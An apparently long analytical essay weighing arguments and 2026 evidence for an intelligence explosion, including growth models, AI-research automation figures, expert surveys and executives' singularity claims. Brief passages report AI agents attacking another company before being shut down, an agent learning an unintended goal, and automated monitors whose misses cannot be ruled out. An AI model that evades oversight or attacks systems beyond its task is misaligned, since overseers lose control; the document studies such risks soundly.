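| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

When r is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. When r is 2, the first doubling takes half a unit, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so such growth would have to break down before t = 1, for example when the machines ran short of chips or electricity.

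In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) notes that many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. Exponential growth can also be very slow. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty.

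In the long run, r = 1 is the line between a safe rise and an explosion, as people often assume, but it matters less for the first thousandfold increase. With k = 1, that increase takes about 10 units of time if r is 0.9, about 7 if r is 1 and about 5 if r is 1.1. The constant k can matter much more. With k = 100, a system with r = 0.5 increases a thousandfold in about 0.6 units, whereas with k = 0.01, a system with r = 2 needs almost 100. Diminishing returns therefore don't guarantee that people will have time to adjust.

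### What r stands for

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the quantity behind r "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its present intelligence to improve itself. He considers it the key issue for Good's intelligence explosion.

Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the design effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If design effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, then the rate of improvement is proportional to I^r, where r depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. If it rises with the square root of I, r is 0.5, and if it falls in inverse proportion to I, r is 2. Thorstad reports that in one hyperbolic version Bostrom worked out, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold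 within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Measuring r is hard because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Walsh points out that if intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Skill at chess or Go, for example, can be validly measured by Elo rating or by odds of winning. Each 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds.

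Nobody has observed a system improving itself while everything else stayed the same. Companies add chips, staff and data every year, and all of these make the next system better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributes it to reasoning models, which people developed. A new method can speed up progress for a while without the machines contributing much to their own improvement, so acceleration does not prove that r is above 1.

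### Why improvement might slow down

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are easy, and the fish that remain are deeper and harder to fool. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. They kept up the pace only because the industry used far more labour and capital.

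If improvements shrink fast enough, their total has a limit even if they never end. Suppose a system's first round of self-improvement raises its intelligence from 1 to 1.5, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence rises to 1.75, then 1.875, and never reaches 2. Walsh uses this example to show that a machine could improve itself forever without a runaway rise in intelligence.

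In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. In a passage that Walsh quotes, they argue that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They expect this "complexity brake" to slow the attempt to understand human cognition. Pattern learning avoids part of this obstacle, since DeepMind did not need a theory of how Go masters think to train AlphaGo Zero. But developers who work without such a theory also lack the understanding that would help them check the result.

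Fast growth can also be the first part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The physicist Theodore Modis made this argument against the singularity in 2012. One standard S-curve changes the exponential model by adding a ceiling, M:

dI/dt = k × I × (1 − I/M)

If M is 1,000, a system at I = 10 still grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and one at I = 500 grows at half of it. People living through the early stage could not easily tell this growth from exponential growth. A 1960 model of world population implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

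The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a levelling-off of AI progress unlikely because no flattening is visible yet. This is a weak reason, because the arithmetic above shows that an S-curve barely flattens while it is far below its ceiling. But Modis's argument does not establish how high the ceiling is. Progress could follow an S-curve whether the ceiling is twice human ability or a thousand times human ability, and the higher ceiling would still leave people far behind.

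The slowest part of a process can limit the speed of the whole. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, so the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. He also expects physical limits to slow improvement, since new hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and machines can't make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

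Walsh doubts that a system that is good at a task will also be good at improving itself. He argues that speed alone is not enough, adapting a joke of Vinge's that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. He also wrote in 2016 that deep learning had become good at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. That is no longer a good description, because in a study by Wen and colleagues, copies of Claude found training methods that beat ones two researchers had spent a week tuning, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule.

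Another of Walsh's arguments is stronger. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that faster machines hardly help. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time. Such problems limit a superintelligence as well as people, though Walsh acknowledges that approximate methods often work in practice. He objects to the idea of a runaway rise in machine intelligence, but he accepts that superintelligence is possible, and in 2016 he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.

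### Chalmers's reply to diminishing returns

Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns could stop an intelligence explosion but doubts that they will. His argument requires that increases in intelligence produce at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. As evidence, he cites the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person, which he regards as fairly small, even though Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

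Small changes in this assumption lead to very different results. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the starting system. If the gains begin at 10% but each is a tenth smaller than the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), no generation exceeds about 2.65 times the starting level.

Thorstad replies that Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns will stay high for many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer, so the example reflects one particular skill rather than intelligence. Both criticisms are right, and they leave Chalmers with little evidence for a rise of many orders of magnitude.

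People who agree with Chalmers can reply that even if ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers can grow too. Transistor research became eighteen times less productive, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies hired more people and bought better equipment. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than research becomes harder, and we can't tell whether it will for AI from Turing's career or the history of drug discovery.

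Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvements in Elo ratings for chess and Go, in protein folding and in weather forecasting. His argument is weaker for games, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. It is stronger for weather forecasting, because users want extra days of accurate forecasts, and those have increased only linearly.

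He puts the burden of proof on people who predict a sustained explosion, which is fair for predictions of thousandfold growth in months. But much less growth could change the human position. At the company whose reviewers could not keep up with AI-written code, the number of changes had only about tripled.

### Feedback loops in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues replace the single number I with quantities that companies could measure. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. More efficient algorithms make systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each of these effects by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the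 rate of discovery by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Earlier discoveries can also directly make later ones easier or harder, so the paper adds that effect to the loop. The total plays the same role as r in the simple model. Growth slows if the total is below 1, unless people supply more researchers or chips, while a total above 1 means progress speeds up without more of either, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

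To estimate whether AI research has reached this point, they rearrange the condition:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate the first term at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third term at 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

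The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop a strength of roughly 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI speeds up the labour by a factor of about 1.55. At that rate, the gain is less than 3% a point and the loop's strength is under 0.2. METR found serious problems with an earlier Anthropic staff survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. In the same review, METR criticised Anthropic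 for overlooking that AI research could speed up a great deal before machines fully automate it.

The calculation is very sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they also cite one of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. With the higher estimate, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. A gain of 9% a point would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while Redwood Research's figure still would not. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI is not yet in such an acceleration, but these data can't rule it out with much confidence. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

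Even if the self-improvement loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each take an hour, and AI can speed up only one of them. If that step becomes instantaneous, training takes one hour instead of two and gets no faster until somebody speeds up the other step. Such a burst has been called a growth spurt. Experiments are one possible bottleneck, because an AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for a test run to finish. One estimate is that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

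More money can relieve some bottlenecks. A more capable system earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make the next one more capable. This loop is slower than the one through algorithms, since building data centres takes time. But it is already large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the computing commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus at roughly $800 billion.

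A strong self-improvement loop might also produce a system that is superhuman mainly at AI research, because programs can measure an algorithm's speed but not easily measure improvements in a system's judgment about medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues consider a rapid rise in narrow abilities more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover learning methods that work in every field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the usual assumption that general superintelligence will arrive soon after machines automate AI research.

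### How much of the research machines now do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By then, human review of that code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. However, the amount of code written is a poor measure of research, because the decision to run one experiment can matter more than a hundred routine lines.

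In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it.

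The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact numbers are uncertain. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. Because both are Claude models, they may apply the same mistaken standard for what counts as leading. The index could also easily undercount work that people do in conversation or in their heads, since it leaves few records. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key measures.

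A share of 26% also doesn't mean that research has become 26% faster. Suppose all tasks take equally long and are done one after another. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude helps with the other tasks, or lower, because supervising and correcting it takes time.

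Evidence on the pace of progress is less dramatic than the index. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September essay by the writer Ramez Naam, interprets results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Todd's earlier *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. These findings are evidence against an intelligence explosion already being under way, but they are compatible with a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 times.

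They are a weaker guide to the next few years, since the loop could strengthen as automation spreads. If machines did 90% of the tasks instantly in the example above, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be a hundred times as fast. Most of the speed-up would come near the end, when few tasks were left for humans. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

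### The human share as a measure of the relation

The human share of AI research directly measures one part of how people and machines relate, because this research determines what later machines will be like. If the share fell to zero, people would no longer take part in making the systems they live with. At AL4, a person still gives the instruction and supervises the result, so the system remains a tool or a partner in the terms used earlier. At AL5, the system would find the problem, decide how to respond, test a solution and deploy it. The rise from 1% to 26% shows that machines are taking over a great deal of labour, but the share at AL5, where people would also give up authority over the task, is still zero.

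The index does not measure how well people supervise. Mint reports that in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. Having people review fifty cases a week may be enough if the monitors are good. The low blocking rate doesn't show whether they are, because it could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed their mistakes.

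It also treats people as one group. The human share covers only Anthropic's employees, and nearly everyone else already has no part in the research. A change from 74% to 10% would transform an engineer's job there, but a patient or a voter might notice only that the systems were improving faster.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measurements that would fill some of these gaps, including how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital and how often AI systems subvert the work. Tracking researchers' time could reveal that they spent most of their day approving reports they had no time to read, even if the automation index stayed the same.

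Companies also partly choose how much of their research people do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that machines could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that companies have handed over to machines. A company could keep people in charge of decisions that machines were able to make, or hand decisions over before the machines were ready. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", its core business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that later models could inherit flaws from the ones that helped build them, and that development could become too fast to evaluate and safeguard, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will not slow development without the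 rest of the industry.

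## How researchers have assessed the claims

A company's plan to build self-improving AI, such as the one Anthropic describes to investors, is not evidence that a singularity will follow. Academic work should offer better evidence, and one way to judge it is to follow a single paper from its data to its conclusion. *Super-forecasting the ‘technological singularity’ risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) starts with machines that learn patterns and ends with advice on how people should deal with superintelligences, so it covers nearly the whole argument.

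### From search trends to coalitions

Radanliev and colleagues define AI as an "autonomous and self-evolving system" that can learn from unknown and unpredictable patterns in data. They write that if organisations keep using AI for defence and security, it could eventually lead to a singularity, but they don't explain how. Good's hypothesis requires software that can design better software of its own kind. Software that learns to spot a new kind of network attack has found a pattern that nobody wrote down, but it has not learned to do this.

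The definition also fits their own examples badly. They later describe current AI as "simply algorithms" and count ordinary spam filters as AI. They claim that every AI algorithm in use comes from one invented 34 years earlier, citing the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the method that calculates the gradients for a network with several layers. But they list four kinds of classifier for detecting intruders (neural networks, support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers), and only neural networks use backpropagation.

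Their statement that a singularity "seems inevitable" depends on a citation to Good, who gave an argument for an intelligence explosion and a wrong date for the first ultraintelligent machine. In the same sentence they say they want to reduce the probability of a singularity, which would be impossible if it were inevitable. Perhaps they mean that people can reduce the harm, which is a sensible aim, but then they would need to say what harm they expect and why.

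The researchers used Google Trends, which scores searches for a term from 0 to 100 relative to the highest point on the chart. In February 2021, "cybersecurity" scored 73, "AI" 61 and "cyber risk" 3. They conclude that the world cares more about securing computers than about the risks of connecting them. The scores do show that people searched for "cybersecurity" about 20% more than for "AI". But "cyber risk" is a phrase that insurers and auditors use, and somebody worried about a stolen password would search for something else. How often people search for these terms also has no bearing on whether machines will surpass humans.

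Radanliev and colleagues searched three academic databases for their literature review, but none of the five reviews in their table of the state of the art is about superintelligence. The five cover subjects such as smart cities and antimalware software. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary cyber risk is hard to quantify because organisations don't collect the necessary data.

"Super-forecasting" usually refers to work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some people predict world events unusually well. Researchers can identify such people because each forecast has a probability and a deadline. A common score is:

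(probability given − outcome)²

A probability forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave 50% scores 0.25. Radanliev and colleagues give no probabilities and mostly vague dates such as "in near future", so nobody could score their forecasts. One forecast, that attackers will corrupt the data on which defensive systems train, describes a technique for which their own table already lists tools. Others are reasonable security advice, such as the warning that academic researchers test defences on old data while attackers share and improve their tools.

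They then outline seven algorithms to protect against rogue AI, describing what each would have to do but not building any of them. As verification, they report that the plan complies with a software framework from the chip company Nvidia and with a think tank's report. This compliance does not show that the plan would stop an attack by a person, let alone a superintelligence.

In their conclusion, Radanliev and colleagues argue that because two intelligent people can see the world in completely opposite ways, artificial superintelligences would probably disagree too, and humanity could form coalitions with "like-minded" ones. This doesn't follow, because superintelligences could disagree with each other without any of them siding with humanity, just as two property developers can disagree about whether to build flats or offices on a meadow without either being an ally of the skylarks that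 nest there. People would also need to know which superintelligence was sincere and have something to offer that it wanted. A few lines earlier, Radanliev and colleagues say that it is difficult or impossible to predict human life after a singularity, so they should have been equally cautious about predicting alliances. Research on chains of AI overseers contains a more careful version of their idea, but the overseers' estimated chances against a much stronger system were at best about even.

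### What surveys of experts measure

Surveying many researchers avoids depending on one team's reasoning. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues emailed people who had presented papers at two machine learning conferences in 2015, NeurIPS and ICML. One question presented the argument for an intelligence explosion, which says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents rated the chance that this argument is "broadly correct".

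| Answer | Probability it stood for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half the respondents chose "about even" or higher, and half chose lower. If each answer stands for roughly the middle of its range, the average is about 43%. So experts as a group neither dismiss the intelligence explosion nor expect it.

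The question is easier to agree with than it looks. A researcher who thinks machines will never do nearly all research could still answer "quite likely", because the question supposes that they do. Because the wording is "could", people can also agree that a feedback loop is possible without thinking it will happen. The question is also about the speed of technology, whereas Good's argument was about the intelligence of machines.

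Nonresponse may also have skewed the result, because only about a fifth of the researchers contacted took part. Of those who did, 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely". The share among all the researchers contacted would be about 6% if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, and about 85% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but people with strong views about superintelligence may well be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

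Grace and colleagues repeated the question in late 2023 in a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Slightly more than half now chose "about even" or higher, so opinion on this argument had hardly changed. But the typical forecast now gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey only a year before.

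The same survey shows how much wording can affect the answers. When the researchers asked about machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task, the forecast date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take another 69 years. Respondents may have pictured a laboratory system in one case and a robot working as a plumber in the other. Because the forecast changes this much with the phrasing, it is weak evidence for any particular date.

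The 2023 survey also predates reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Skill in machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on how fast an economy can absorb inventions. Most importantly, the question about an intelligence explosion did not cover who would set the machines' goals or check their work. A respondent could expect technology to advance ten times faster with people still in charge, or expect slow progress and a gradual loss of control.

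### Whether "singularity" means one thing

Surveys can measure opinion about a claim only if respondents understand it the same way. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that people call the singularity. Kurzweil held that technological change accelerates along a curve smooth enough to extrapolate. Vinge thought that smarter minds would make the future unpredictable, and Good expected machines to improve themselves in a runaway loop. Yudkowsky argued that the bold versions of these ideas contradict each other. For example, if nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive, a curve cannot be extrapolated through that point to get a date such as 2045.

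Someone who believes in a singularity can reply that the modest versions are compatible, since technology might accelerate until machines begin to improve themselves, after which prediction becomes harder. This is a good reply, but it requires giving up some confident claims. If Vinge is right that the future will be unpredictable, he can't also be sure that machines would refuse to be anyone's tool. The strong form of his view also undermines every other forecast of how people and superintelligence will relate.

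Müller thinks the problem lies in the assumptions behind superintelligence and the singularity, not only in the name. He writes that, despite some efforts, nobody has investigated these assumptions in detail. He wrote this in April 2020, although the preprint appeared in August 2025, so it doesn't assess later work. Thorstad and others have since examined the assumption that returns to research won't diminish. Müller's main example is still useful. He says that Kurzweil and Bostrom treat intelligence as a single quantity, so that any two minds can be ranked, without discussing at length what intelligence is.

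The University of Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make the same point about present systems. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, because a system that was better than people at every task that matters would outclass them even if nobody could combine the tasks into one score. The criticism is much more effective against calculations of how fast "intelligence" doubles, and against anyone who treats success in mathematics as a sign of good judgement about people.

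Müller defends discussing the singularity even if it is improbable, because sceptics may be wrong and the consequences would be enormous. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. This is a reason to study the question, but it doesn't make any particular story more credible, since anyone can invent a catastrophe and give it a 1% chance. Müller also mentions opponents who would spend less effort on existential risk and more on the "small" problems of existing systems. He sees religious undertones in the talk of omniscient beings and immortality. These might explain why the idea attracts people, but they don't show that it is wrong.

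### Human agency and misplaced authority

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to the idea that the singularity is inevitable. "I do not think the technology is creating itself," he has said. He thinks people who believe in human agency can build an economy in which people earn their living and invent their own lives. Embracing the singularity, in his view, would be "a celebration of bad data and bad politics".

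Lanier prefers one belief over another partly because of its effects on society, but a belief can have bad effects and still be true. The factual part of his argument holds up well so far, since people still supervise the research that Claude does at Anthropic, but it will hold up less well if they stop. Lanier has also long argued that AI hides the work of the people whose data it uses. A translation program, for example, depends on millions of sentences by human translators, who seldom receive credit or payment. This argument directly challenges the view that pattern learning makes people unnecessary, although it applies much better to language models than to AlphaGo Zero.

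In 2017 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the singularity "preposterous" and a distraction from more pressing problems. He expected people to become extremely dependent on AI tools, and feared that "we will give them more authority than they warrant". On this view, the relation between people and machines changes because of what people do, even if the machines remain quite ordinary. The company whose reviewers stopped reading much of its AI-written code is an example of how this might happen.

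Dennett's warning about trusting machines too much does not support his dismissal of the singularity, because that habit would be more dangerous with a more capable machine. Someone worried about superintelligence therefore has every reason to share his concern. Dennett also assumes that people can tell how much authority a system warrants. They can estimate this for a program that reads scans by comparing its answers with later diagnoses, but if a system planned an economy, they might have nothing to compare its decisions with.

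In *Human augmentation, not replacement*, a position paper on industrial work, Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should study the quality of the interaction between people and machines instead of asking whether machines will replace people. One reason is that predictions of replacement depend heavily on what researchers count. One study put 47% of American jobs at high risk from automation, while another found that only 9% of jobs could be automated. The first study overlooked that machines may be able to do some of the tasks in a job but not all of them.

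Their alternative is to ask who decides what to do and who works out how to do it. They take the four resulting types from earlier research on organisations. A warehouse can illustrate them:

| Who decides what to do | Who works out how | Type of technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Assisting | A worker chooses an order, plans the packing and has a robot arm lift the boxes |
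| Person | Machine | Augmenting | A worker chooses an order and a program finds the best way to pack it |
| Machine | Person | Arresting | A program assigns orders by rules that a manager wrote, and the worker can't change them |
| Machine | Machine | Automating | A program assigns the order and plans the packing, and the worker follows the screen |

Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues consider the first two types empowering and call the other two "mechanization", because the person begins to work like part of the machine. A machine that learns how to pack boxes moves a warehouse from the first row to the second, but the worker stays in charge. The worker loses authority only if somebody also lets the machine decide what to do, which nobody has to do just because the machine can learn. The effect can also differ between people who use the same system. Software that allocates shifts may empower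 the manager who bought it and mechanise the staff.

The weak part of the paper is its claim that machines will never be fully autonomous because people will always have to define their intentions. The developers of the agent that ran past the coin had clear intentions, but the agent learned a different goal. The paper cites an editorial by Logan and Braga as evidence that general AI is still in its infancy, but they wrote that it was too early to reach a conclusion about the singularity. The paper's table would remain useful even if superintelligence arrived, but a person in the situation its second row describes would then have to know whether the machine's method did what they had asked.

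### Declarations that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the *Relentless* podcast in July. "This is the moment." He doesn't seem to have defined the term, and he described the change as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive turning point. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with the unmistakable break Kurzweil described. If the transformation can begin while daily life looks normal and people remain in control, Altman can count any new AI ability as a sign of it, and it is difficult to think of an observation that would show he was wrong.

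The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results. It quotes Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, who thinks the singularity may have arrived because AI can solve mathematical problems that people can't. Elon Musk wrote that AI is "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Both statements may be true, but chess programs were already superhuman at chess in the 1990s, and being superhuman at many things is a much weaker condition than the ones Good, Vinge or Kurzweil had in mind.

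Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He believed that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he quoted Vinge's description of a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He published the text of the lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

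Clark's definition leaves out Vinge's condition that a greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress, and it doesn't include machines that build their successors without help. In May, he had put the chance of such machines by the end of 2028 at about 60%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. So even by his own estimate, the singularity he announced in October was not yet the intelligence explosion Good described.

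Clark's evidence consists mainly of achievements. AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, biologists have used AI to design viruses, and AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment. Anthropic's researchers also produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. These developments are important, but his definition is about the pace of science as a whole, which a list of discoveries does not measure. Clark notes that research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century. Evidence that this decline had reversed would support him directly, but he offers none. His summary of the scientific evidence is also much more cautious than his announcement. He calls the evidence the "first signs that AI systems may be capable of doing science at the frontier".

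The test scores he cited have the same limitation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) notes that his figure of roughly 94% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, covers only the 295 problems in its first three tiers. The article also describes a physics test on which GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished problems right, for less than $3 each. Experts rechecked and changed several of the official answers after models disagreed with them. But the physicists who created the test caution that AI agents have not yet led any new advance in theoretical physics.

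The most widely reported number from the lecture was an American economy worth $44 trillion by 2030. According to 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic's economists modelled three scenarios against a baseline of $33.5 trillion:

| Scenario | US economy in 2030 (2025 prices) | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% |
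| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% |

The extreme scenario assumes that AI takes over complex research and improves itself, with the economy growing by 15.4% a year around 2030. It shows what a singularity might do to the economy, so using it as evidence that one has begun would be circular. It is also hard to reconcile with the quotation from Vinge, since an economist who believed that our models must be discarded would have no reason to trust this one. According to EconoTimes, an IMF staff note ties the economic effects of AI to how widely firms adopt it, which depends on energy supplies, data centres and how organisations change.

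Clark acknowledges that he both describes AI progress and helps cause it. He also has a financial interest in a company that is selling shares. This is a reason to prefer measurements that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make him wrong.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined "Singularity", and considers several definitions himself. He argues that people can still switch the machines off and have not merged with them, and that no machine surpasses experts at everything. He says the Hugging Face attack does not count as loss of control, because a person at OpenAI launched the test and a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, adds that the agents were still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

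| Meaning of "singularity" | What would have to happen | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines in a runaway loop | Claude leads some of Anthropic's AI research, but none of it with full autonomy |
| Kurzweil's merger | People extend their brains with AI | Implants with about a thousand electrodes, mainly for paralysed people |
| Loss of control | People can't stop the systems | OpenAI stopped its agents, but only after they had attacked another company |
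| Clark's faster science | Science as a whole speeds up until people struggle to keep up | Notable results in several fields, without a measurement of the overall pace |

Marcus makes a strong case on definitions, but he concedes more than he seems to notice. He says that greed is the main reason people don't switch AI off. If greed reliably stops them from using the switch, they have less control in practice than the existence of a switch suggests. He also cites companies that hired people again after boasting of replacing them with AI. This is evidence about the labour market, and it would be compatible with an intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories.

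Some critics point to limits in how AI learns. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Bostrom told Business Insider, according to The Week, that current AI is like a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Most current models do fail to learn as they work. But the claim that AI can't make itself smarter needs qualifying, because one Claude model has retrained another to behave better, though in an experiment that people set up.

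Bostrom also sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, and he thinks it may be impossible to know exactly when we enter a singularity. He compares this to falling into a large black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, without noticing any change. Clark used the same image in the title of his lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon". Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is because they have a tested theory of gravity. No comparable theory exists for AI, so if Bostrom's comparison is right, neither Clark nor his critics can be sure whether we have already entered a singularity.

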